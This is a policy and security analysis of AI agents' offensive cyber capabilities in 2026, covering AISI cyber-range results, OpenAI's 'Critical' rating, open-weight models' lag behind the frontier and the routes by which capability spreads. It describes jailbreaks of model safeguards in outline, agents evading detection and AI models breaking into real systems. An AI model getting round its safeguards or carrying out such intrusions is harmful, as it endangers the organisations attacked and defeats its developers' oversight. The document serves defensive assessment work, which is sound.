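Some doublings of the time horizon are easier to achieve than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks. They found that tasks taking a person 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If attack tasks follow the same pattern, some of the fast growth AISI measured in 2025 was in this easier range, since Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon falls in the middle of it. The growth since then would be a bigger improvement than it looks.

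Short security exercises have also nearly stopped being informative. These include "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

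RAND saw a similar change on challenges it had first given to people, who almost never solved the harder ones even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and needed a person's help only when a process hung. In one case a model saved time by building on what a different model had already broken, which is a hazard for testers and for companies that don't clean up properly after an intrusion.

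### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

An agent that can complete one step of an attack may still fail to carry out a whole attack. Cyber ranges test whether it can link many steps together. AISI's first range, The Last Ones, is a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over fully. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

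When an attack requires many steps, a modest improvement in an agent's reliability at each step can take it from almost never completing a cyber range to completing it regularly. If an agent had a 90% chance of succeeding at each of 32 steps, and one failure ended the attack, it would finish about 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it would finish 52% of the time. This calculation is crude because real agents can retry a failed step or find another route.

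Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, covers operational technology, the computers that control physical processes. Mythos Preview failed it at first because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was little evidence about its skill with industrial controls. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. A developer can therefore raise a model's attack capability noticeably without announcing a new model. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

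Both ranges are easier to attack than most real networks of similar size. The agent starts with access to the network, faces no security team or defensive software, and is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once it had access to their networks. The food distributor with the unpatched remote-access product fits that description.

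The models available in mid-2026 looked less capable on another set of ranges. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a June paper from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that agents could exploit real flaws in web software and advance through company-like networks. However, they missed less obvious ways in and lost track of long attacks after the initial break-in, and their results varied widely between runs. When the testers added defences, the agents left warning signs.

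### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and NCSC reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had a weak path for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route.

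Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the fullest press account of the technical report, describes a network with separate corporate, management and research parts. Internal traffic was encrypted or signed, administrators had dedicated machines, and individual computers had automatic protection. The agent began with a network connection but no passwords. Its only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research part.

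| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs solved | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

All three are OpenAI models released between July and November 2026. A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the token cap in AISI's narrow suite.

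The institute was surprised because it had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models also worked in a way that was new to AISI's ranges, forming hypotheses about the hardened systems, designing experiments to test those hypotheses, and building or repairing their own tools.

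Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that the agent is reliable on this network. An agent with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve only about one time in twenty. But all the runs attacked the same network, so defenders can't use them to estimate what share of hardened networks the agent could compromise. Testing on one or two more ranges of equal difficulty would be more useful than another hundred runs on this one.

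### What Zero Energy left out

The most serious flaw in the test was a mistake in the range's router, which let the models reach protected internal services directly, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines as AISI had intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise". The result is still useful, because intruders do get in and security testers often start from such a position on purpose. But it is evidence of what an agent can do after first access, and provides little evidence of whether the agent could have gained that access.

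AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they did not work well in the simulation. It disabled the models' cyber safeguards too. The public version would have been harder to use. *Path to Astra* reports that in OpenAI's own tests of attempts to trick the models, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

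Other differences from a real company made the test easier in some ways and harder in others:

| Difference from a real attack | Probable effect on the agent's task |
|---|---|
| No security team or incident response | Much easier |
| No software updates from September 2026 onwards | Easier, though many companies are further behind |
| No cloud services or cloud-based logins | Unclear, and unlike most companies today |
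| No old or forgotten systems | Harder, because these often provide a way in |
| Little background activity | Easier, because there is less to search through |
| No real users | Harder, with nobody to trick; easier, with nobody to notice |
| No internet access for the agent | Harder |
| No human help | Harder |

The lack of a security team in the tests probably matters most, because a median attack of 15.4 hours leaves defenders time to respond if they are watching. NCSC expects that such attacks would probably be detectable, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. AISI accepts that the results do not show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause harm in a live network.

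AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. A better control program, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which is closer to how most recorded attacks have worked. AISI is right about the models' skill at research and problem-solving, which more resources would only improve. But the test does not show whether the true success rate against a monitored network would be higher or lower than the measured one.

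Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results were not proof that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or evidence that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. Zero Energy may be more secure than many of those networks.

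### Flaws in real software

Tests on simulated networks can't show whether an agent can find new flaws in products people use. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' attack capabilities, examined this with OpenAI before GPT-6 Astra's results on Zero Energy became public. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers three sets of tests. The most demanding set, FrontierCyber, gives the model a security objective against current, off-the-shelf software or hardware with no planted flaw.

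| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| – Easy | 14% | 63% |
| – Medium | 15% | 30% |
| – Hard | 17% | 39% |
| – Elite | None | None |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

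GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days. One, in a widely used open-source database, let an attacker with network access take over the server process. Another, in a common web browser, could be exploited only because one of the browser's protective layers was switched off for the test, so a real attacker would need a second flaw. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the affected companies and projects.

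On Zero Energy, the older of these same two models found no solutions and the newer one had a perfect record. On Irregular's tests, the newer model was roughly two to two and a half times as successful as the older one, a large gain but less dramatic than the Zero Energy results suggest. Zero Energy's long chain of steps probably magnified the difference.

The difficulty labels deserve some scepticism. Irregular assigned them by predicting how hard each challenge would be, and both models did better on "Hard" challenges than on "Medium" ones. People are evidently not very good at predicting what a model will find difficult. The total of 86 out of 226 is more reliable than any claim about which class of target models can now successfully attack.

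The evasion score may matter most to a defender. The model's ability to avoid detection did not change, although its other skills improved sharply. Zero Energy had some automatic protection but no security team, so the perfect scores there came from a test that mostly did not probe this weakness. Google noted in November that real attackers who use frameworks such as ARTEX have also had trouble avoiding detection.

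### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI sorts its models by danger under its Preparedness Framework. Until summer 2026, its strongest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached "High" for cyber capability. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the definition. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

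- It can find zero-days of every severity level in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating when it launched the model in November. AISI said the Zero Energy results supported that rating for both Astra models.

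The evidence is better for the second condition than for the first. Irregular found real zero-days, but GPT-6 Astra solved no Elite challenge, and its success did not extend to fully hardened targets. On Zero Energy, the models received only a goal and worked out their own route through a hardened network, which is close to the second condition, although the router error weakens the claim that they did so from start to finish. The "Critical" rating therefore does not mean "can break into any power station". It is still a sound signal for defenders to bring their plans forward, because a developer that waited for proof on real critical systems would get it too late.

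### Which stages have good tests

The quality of the evidence varies a great deal along the attack chain:

| Stage | Main test evidence | How well measured |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Agents map simulated networks from the inside; few tests cover choosing and studying a victim from outside | Partly |
| Finding flaws and writing exploits | AISI's narrow suite; Irregular's tests on real products | Well |
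| First access from outside | AISI's ranges start with network access | Poorly |
| Movement inside the network | The Last Ones, Cooling Tower, Zero Energy | Well, but only without defenders |
| Staying hidden and keeping access | Irregular's evasion tasks; warning signs in *AgentCyberRange* | Poorly |
| Theft, disruption and extortion | Cooling Tower, for disruption only | Poorly |

In real attacks, agents running under ARTEX and similar frameworks have repeatedly gained first access through default or leaked passwords, so the lack of laboratory tests at that stage shouldn't reassure defenders. Real attacks provide much less evidence about evasion, because they are recorded only after somebody notices them.

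AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version of Zero Energy and to test agents from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. This should separately measure how well agents break in and how well they move around once inside. Sperisen and colleagues point out that adding live defenders makes tests far more complex and expensive to build, and that the results then depend on how skilled the defenders are. An agent that beats an inexperienced night shift may still lose to a well-staffed security team, so a single pass or fail would not be enough to judge it.

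## How does attack capability spread from leading AI developers to other actors?

A new attack capability usually appears first in a closed model from one of a few leading American companies. Other actors can misuse that model, buy access to it from a reseller, or steal its weights. They can also wait for an open-weight model to match it, which took roughly four to seven months in the first half of 2026. Defenders have about that long to prepare before the capability becomes available without safeguards.

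### Misusing a closed model, or renting someone else's access

Anyone who can open an account can try to misuse a closed model as soon as it is released, but they have to get past the developer's safeguards. For example, OpenAI makes GPT-6 Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk.

These safeguards slow attackers down but don't stop all of them. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that probably no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. It expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of attack skills at once. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find and to detect successful ones quickly, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days partly for that purpose.

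People whom a developer has banned, or who live where it doesn't sell access to its models, can buy access from a reseller. Resellers open accounts in bulk under false identities or steal API keys from paying customers. In February 2026 Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had stolen customers' keys to its AI services and sold access along with instructions for evading the safeguards. That group's customers mainly wanted forbidden images, but a hacker could buy access in the same way.

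Buying access through a reseller hides who the buyer is, but the safeguards stay in place, and the buyer loses access whenever the developer closes the account. The reseller may also be able to read everything the buyer sends. A careful intelligence agency would probably dislike that, but an opportunistic criminal may not care.

### Downloading, copying or stealing a model

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, and its safeguards do little to prevent misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers have also found open-weight safeguards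 easy to bypass.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle for the largest models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, the model would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, so an attacker needs a cluster of expensive chips or a hosting company that runs the model for customers. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and would need about 160 gigabytes at the same precision, which fits on one well-equipped server.

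Developers can also copy skills from a rival's model by distillation. They send the stronger model a very large number of prompts, collect its answers and train their own model on them. Only organisations that can train large models can do this, but if they publish the resulting model, anyone can use it. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, and Moonshot had not responded, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*.

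Distillation may transfer attack skills poorly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general tests but badly at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is because Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so a set of Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced attacks. This is plausible, but the scores would look the same if Moonshot had simply not trained Kimi K3 much on exploits.

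A developer can also build these skills without help from a rival. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Exploits suit this training because a computer can check whether they work. Blocking distillation would therefore slow some developers, but not those willing to set up their own exercises.

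Stealing a closed model's weights removes the developer's control immediately. RAND's study of weight security treats attackers at every level as a threat, but state agencies are the most likely to get into a well-defended company and can most easily afford to run what they steal. Insiders could also leak weights. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and a download link appeared on a public forum about a week later. If a thief published a frontier model this way, everyone else's lag behind the leading developers would fall to almost nothing.

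### Frameworks and services

Almost anyone can use a public offensive framework such as ARTEX, but the main obstacle is that it can't make up for a model that is too weak.

A good control program, the software that manages a model, can partly make up for lacking access to the most capable models. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes how the security engineer Niels Provos used one with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which were on general sale, to replicate findings from the restricted Mythos model. An attacker with a better control program may therefore achieve some frontier results before any open-weight model matches the frontier.

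People who don't want to run even a framework themselves can buy attack capability as a service. Ransomware gangs have worked this way for years. One group maintains the software, and others carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. Anthropic's August 2025 report described a seller who had used Claude to build ransomware and offered it for $400 to $1,200. A service built on AI agents could carry out the whole attack for the customer. Such a business has to advertise, take payments and build a reputation, all of which give police something to investigate.

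### AISI's measurement of the open-weight lag

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at cyberattacks. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks from its narrow suite, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then matched each open-weight model to a closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between their release dates. It made the same comparison on its cyber ranges, where each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

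| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag comes from GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time. In internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. The comparison on narrow tasks held when AISI used its full suite of 96 tasks and raised the token limit to 50 million. AISI considers the cyber range results weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

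The open-weight models were much cheaper to run:

| Model | One range run of 100 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

The cost figures for open-weight models are estimates based on the developers' advertised prices, because AISI ran the models through other providers. At these prices, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times for the cost of one Opus run. This would help someone try the same simple attack on 71 companies, but it would help much less against a single company if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

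### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 came out in the same month. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested its ability to write exploits with ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model earns points for each stage it reaches on the way to a full exploit, which means running its own code on the target.

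| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: average steps out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench: score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Kimi K3 also finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody gave it initial access. AISI had reached nearly the same conclusion about Mythos Preview in April. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests.

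Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found mixed results. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly evaluated model had solved any of them by the end of 2025. But Kimi K3 solved none of Irregular's challenges on real products. It was much better at working through a long attack than at finding and exploiting new flaws.

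### Why one lag figure misleads

How far Kimi K3 lags behind leading models depends on which result is used. It first finished The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview did. It averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about five months older. It failed every attempt to write a full exploit, so its lag behind the models that could write them was still growing.

Even the average number of steps completed is a rough measure, because a model that completes half the steps on The Last Ones has done less than half the work. The later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

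A month later, GLM-5.3 largely closed the gap with Mythos Preview on exploits. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. It also hijacked the target program in 4% of tasks on a harder Anthropic test, where GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had both failed completely. On these results, GLM-5.3 was four to five months behind. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a combined index of cyber tests. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes this index, also publishes one for general ability, where it found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

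A lag in months also doesn't show how large the capability gap between the two models is. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it is 1.8 times as long as the horizon of a model four months behind, and 2.8 times as long as that of a model seven months behind. When the frontier advances faster, the same lag means a larger gap.

### A simple model of the delay

The lag between models is only part of the wait, because attackers must also get the new model working and decide to use it. A simple model adds these delays up:

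Date of access = frontier date + model lag + tooling lag + adoption lag

The model lag is the time until an open-weight model has the same skill. The tooling lag is the time until a control program can use that skill. The adoption lag is the time a given class of actor then needs to learn about the system, set it up and attack with it.

AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months is adequate for the model lag, but there is less evidence for the tooling and adoption lags. Frameworks such as ARTEX readily accept new models, so a tooling lag of up to one month seems reasonable for an organised criminal group. ARTEX came out in July 2026 and attackers were using it by August, which suggests an adoption lag of one or two months. For opportunists, the table uses guesses of one to three months for tooling and two to six months for adoption.

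| | Capability first seen in April 2026 | Capability first seen in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Mythos Preview (7 April) | GPT-6 Astra (rated Critical on 1 September) |
| Open-weight model matches it | August to November 2026 | January to April 2027 |
| Organised criminals use it | September 2026 to February 2027 | February to July 2027 |
| Opportunists use it | November 2026 to August 2027 | April 2027 to January 2028 |

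The April column can already be checked against events. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, so an open-weight model that could finish The Last Ones arrived slightly before the predicted window, although it was less reliable than Mythos Preview. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, so an open-weight model that could write exploits arrived near the early end of the window. Defenders should therefore plan around the early dates. There is less evidence about the later rows, since most attacks recorded by November relied on leaked passwords and bad configuration, which don't require a model as good as Mythos Preview.

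The September column is less certain. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.3 managed full exploits in about 12% of attempts. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Open-weight developers are therefore far behind, and lags measured before this jump may underestimate how long they will take to catch up. But AISI gave the same warning in July about the April 2026 jump, and open-weight models matched much of that jump within weeks.

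Adding the delays together has two other weaknesses. It overstates the wait if attackers build their tools before the new AI model arrives, as they can with a framework that accepts any model. It also covers only the open-weight route. Actors gain access through whichever route is fastest, so a state agency that steals the weights or finds a good jailbreak could already have the September capability.

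### EternalBlue and Cobalt Strike

Attack tools have leaked from powerful organisations to weaker ones before. One was EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency developed for a flaw in Windows file sharing.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft issues a fix | 0 |
| 14 April | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes the exploit | 31 |
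| 12 May | WannaCry, a worm that locks files for ransom, spreads worldwide | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya, a destructive worm, spreads from Ukraine | 105 |

The tooling and adoption lags for WannaCry totalled 28 days. By then, the fix had been available for almost two months, but many organisations had not installed it. NotPetya still infected computers six weeks after WannaCry had made the danger widely known, partly because it could also use stolen passwords to spread to computers that had the fix. The American and British governments attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to the Russian military. The episode supports the short adoption lags in the model, at least for capable attackers.

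EternalBlue is a poor comparison in other respects. It exploited a single flaw, so one update fixed it. An attack agent can look for new flaws, and no update protects against that ability. Defenders can also use the model behind the agent to find their own weaknesses first, whereas EternalBlue was useful for little except attacking or testing unpatched Windows computers.

Cobalt Strike is a closer match for the frameworks. This commercial program, released in 2012, lets security testers imitate an intruder who has already got into a network. The vendor screened its customers, but criminals used pirated copies, and by 2016 a gang was using it to rob banks. In November 2020 what appeared to be reconstructed source code turned up online. In March 2023 Microsoft, the tool's owner Fortra and a health-sector security group obtained a US court order against servers running pirated copies. In June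 2024 police in several countries took down 593 internet addresses in a joint operation. Fortra reported in 2025 that it was seeing 80% fewer unauthorised copies than two years earlier.

Screening customers delayed criminal use of Cobalt Strike for a few years, and enforcement reduced it only after about a decade. ARTEX had no such delay because its author released it to everyone at once. Enforcement will probably also be harder this time, because pirated copies of Cobalt Strike connect to control servers that investigators can recognise, whereas an open-weight model can run undetected on a private machine. The frameworks also increasingly work without the skilled operator that Cobalt Strike needed.

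### Staged access

Developers can give defenders more time to prepare before other actors catch up by releasing a new model to defenders first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations used the model to look for flaws in critical software. They found more than 10,000, according to Fasano and colleagues. But progress is now limited by how quickly maintainers can fix the flaws. Aspen Digital reports that maintainers had patched only 75 by 22 May, and that several had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they lacked the staff to fix them.

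Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners before releasing its weights openly. Baptista and Chen quote a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI who thought Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to publicly justify such a delay on safety grounds. The delay lasted two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is enough time to test the model, but far too little for most software companies to find the flaws it can exploit, fix them and distribute the updates.

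Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it promised to release by 4 November. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own cyber test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It still beat its predecessor. Such restraint is worth having, but it lengthens the lag between leading developers and other actors only if every developer of a comparable open-weight model does the same. In October China proposed export controls on some AI tools for creating malware and finding vulnerabilities. These controls could matter a great deal if they cover published weights, since Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models.

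### The American restrictions of June 2026

On 12 June the US Commerce Department took a much blunter measure, ordering Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The department ended the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

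The government gave Anthropic few details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic found that the jailbreak revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the example shows how hard it is to block attackers without blocking defenders, since programmers make the same request every day to secure their own software.

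The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce had previously advised that using software remotely was not an export, and lawyers at Mayer Brown call the department's claim of authority over a model "novel". A customer with staff in Canada sued. More importantly, the order did not cover open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, which came out the same month.

### Do restrictions buy time or exclude defenders?

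Restrictions seem to delay the spread of attack capability somewhat. When Mythos Preview appeared in April, no open-weight model could do what it did, and none came close at writing exploits until August. Uren (2026) argued in Lawfare in June that open-weight models had already made the debate over restricting Mythos moot, but this was about two months premature, since GLM-5.2 could not produce a full exploit on ExploitBench. By the end of August, open-weight models had largely matched Mythos Preview's April abilities, but American companies had moved further ahead by then.

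Critics respond that determined attackers get around restrictions while law-abiding defenders wait for permission. OpenAI admitted that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it wanted, and that extra checks could interrupt legitimate security work. Restrictions may also push customers towards foreign open-weight models, an analyst at Counterpoint Research told The Telegraph India. Those models can help defenders in an emergency. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used one of them, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026.

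In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos has the better argument for hospitals and small companies, which rarely have staff who could use a frontier model for defense, while Delangue's argument is stronger for technology companies that do.

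Staged access works best when it reaches the people who fix widely used software. The food distributor in the earlier example would gain little from its own access to Mythos, but it would gain a lot if the maker of its remote-access product used Mythos to find and fix the flaw before criminals had a comparable model, and the distributor then installed the fix. The June suspension temporarily cut off everyone's access to Fable 5, including software makers', so it harmed defenders considerably and was unlikely to slow an attacker with an open-weight model.

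Securing model weights has fewer drawbacks because no legitimate user loses access to the model. It protects a lead of only some months over open-weight models, so theft probably isn't worth the effort for most criminals. A state agency may value those months much more, particularly if it wants to find zero-days before anyone else does. Developers would also have to secure a model from the moment they train it, since a thief could steal it before its release.

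## Which actors would use attack agents, and what would each gain?

Attack agents help almost every kind of attacker, but in different ways. An intelligence agency can run more operations at once, a criminal group can attack victims that were once too small to be worth the effort, and an amateur can attempt attacks that used to be too difficult. Cases from 2026 show all of these gains. The only randomised trial found little effect, but it tested chatbots from 2025.

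### Three kinds of uplift

Attack agents can let an actor carry out harder attacks than it could otherwise manage, run more attacks, or spend less on each one.

The skill that attack agents provide matters most to people who have little of their own. A leading intelligence agency already employs people who can develop exploits for previously undocumented software flaws. In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to develop such an exploit for WordPress, the software behind many websites. It worked against at least four victims, according to Anthropic.

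Such an agency is more likely to run short of skilled staff. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites the analyst Jon Bateman, who documented that Russian cyber activity in Ukraine became cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion, as the initial technical resources ran out. Agents working in parallel could have maintained the initial pace.

Cost matters most to criminals. Suppose an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and a successful break-in earns a ransom G but costs m to turn into money, through negotiation and laundering. The attempt is profitable on average if:

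p(G − m) > c, or equivalently G > m + c/p

As a hypothetical example, if a human intruder's attempt costs $5,000 and succeeds 5% of the time, and m is $10,000, the ransom must exceed $110,000 for the attack to be profitable. If an agent's attempt costs $50 and succeeds 2% of the time, the ransom must exceed $12,500. The agent succeeds less often, yet it makes the food distributor a profitable target. Even if the agent cost nothing, attacking a victim who can pay only $8,000 would be unprofitable, because the agent does not reduce m, which is more than the victim can pay.

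### What NCSC expected in 2024

NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, estimated how much AI would help three groups of attackers over the following two years. Its scale has four levels, from lowest to highest: minimal, moderate, "uplift" and significant.

| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
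|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Tools (malware, exploits) | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Movement inside the network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Theft of data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI and covered a period that ended in January 2026. Some of the evidence against it dates from after that period.

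Reconnaissance now deserves a higher rating in every column. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group in Changsha whose agents searched continuously for exposed systems and used what they found to widen each new search. Amateurs can get something similar from a free framework. The UK's NCSC warned in November 2026 that, within minutes, agents can find weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*.

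The NCSC expected AI to help attackers most with phishing and passwords. It still helps there, but attackers have been shifting their use of it to later stages of an attack. In Guru and colleagues' sample of banned accounts, phishing fell by 8.6% between the first and second halves of the year to March 2026, while account discovery, which usually follows a break-in, rose by 8.9%. Phishing is often unnecessary with the frameworks because they can break in using guessed or leaked passwords.

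The forecast was least accurate about the tools attackers would need. NCSC thought advanced uses would require large collections of exploit data, which only some states were likely to have. In practice, attackers have used general-purpose commercial models. The Changsha group, which included two undergraduates, automated its research on network appliances and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. NCSC had already revised its view by its May 2025 assessment.

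Less-skilled attackers can now also get help moving through a network, although NCSC had expected them to get none. One criminal operation went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. But this kind of help was still rare in the year to March 2026. The few accounts in Guru and colleagues' sample that used Claude to move through networks had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample.

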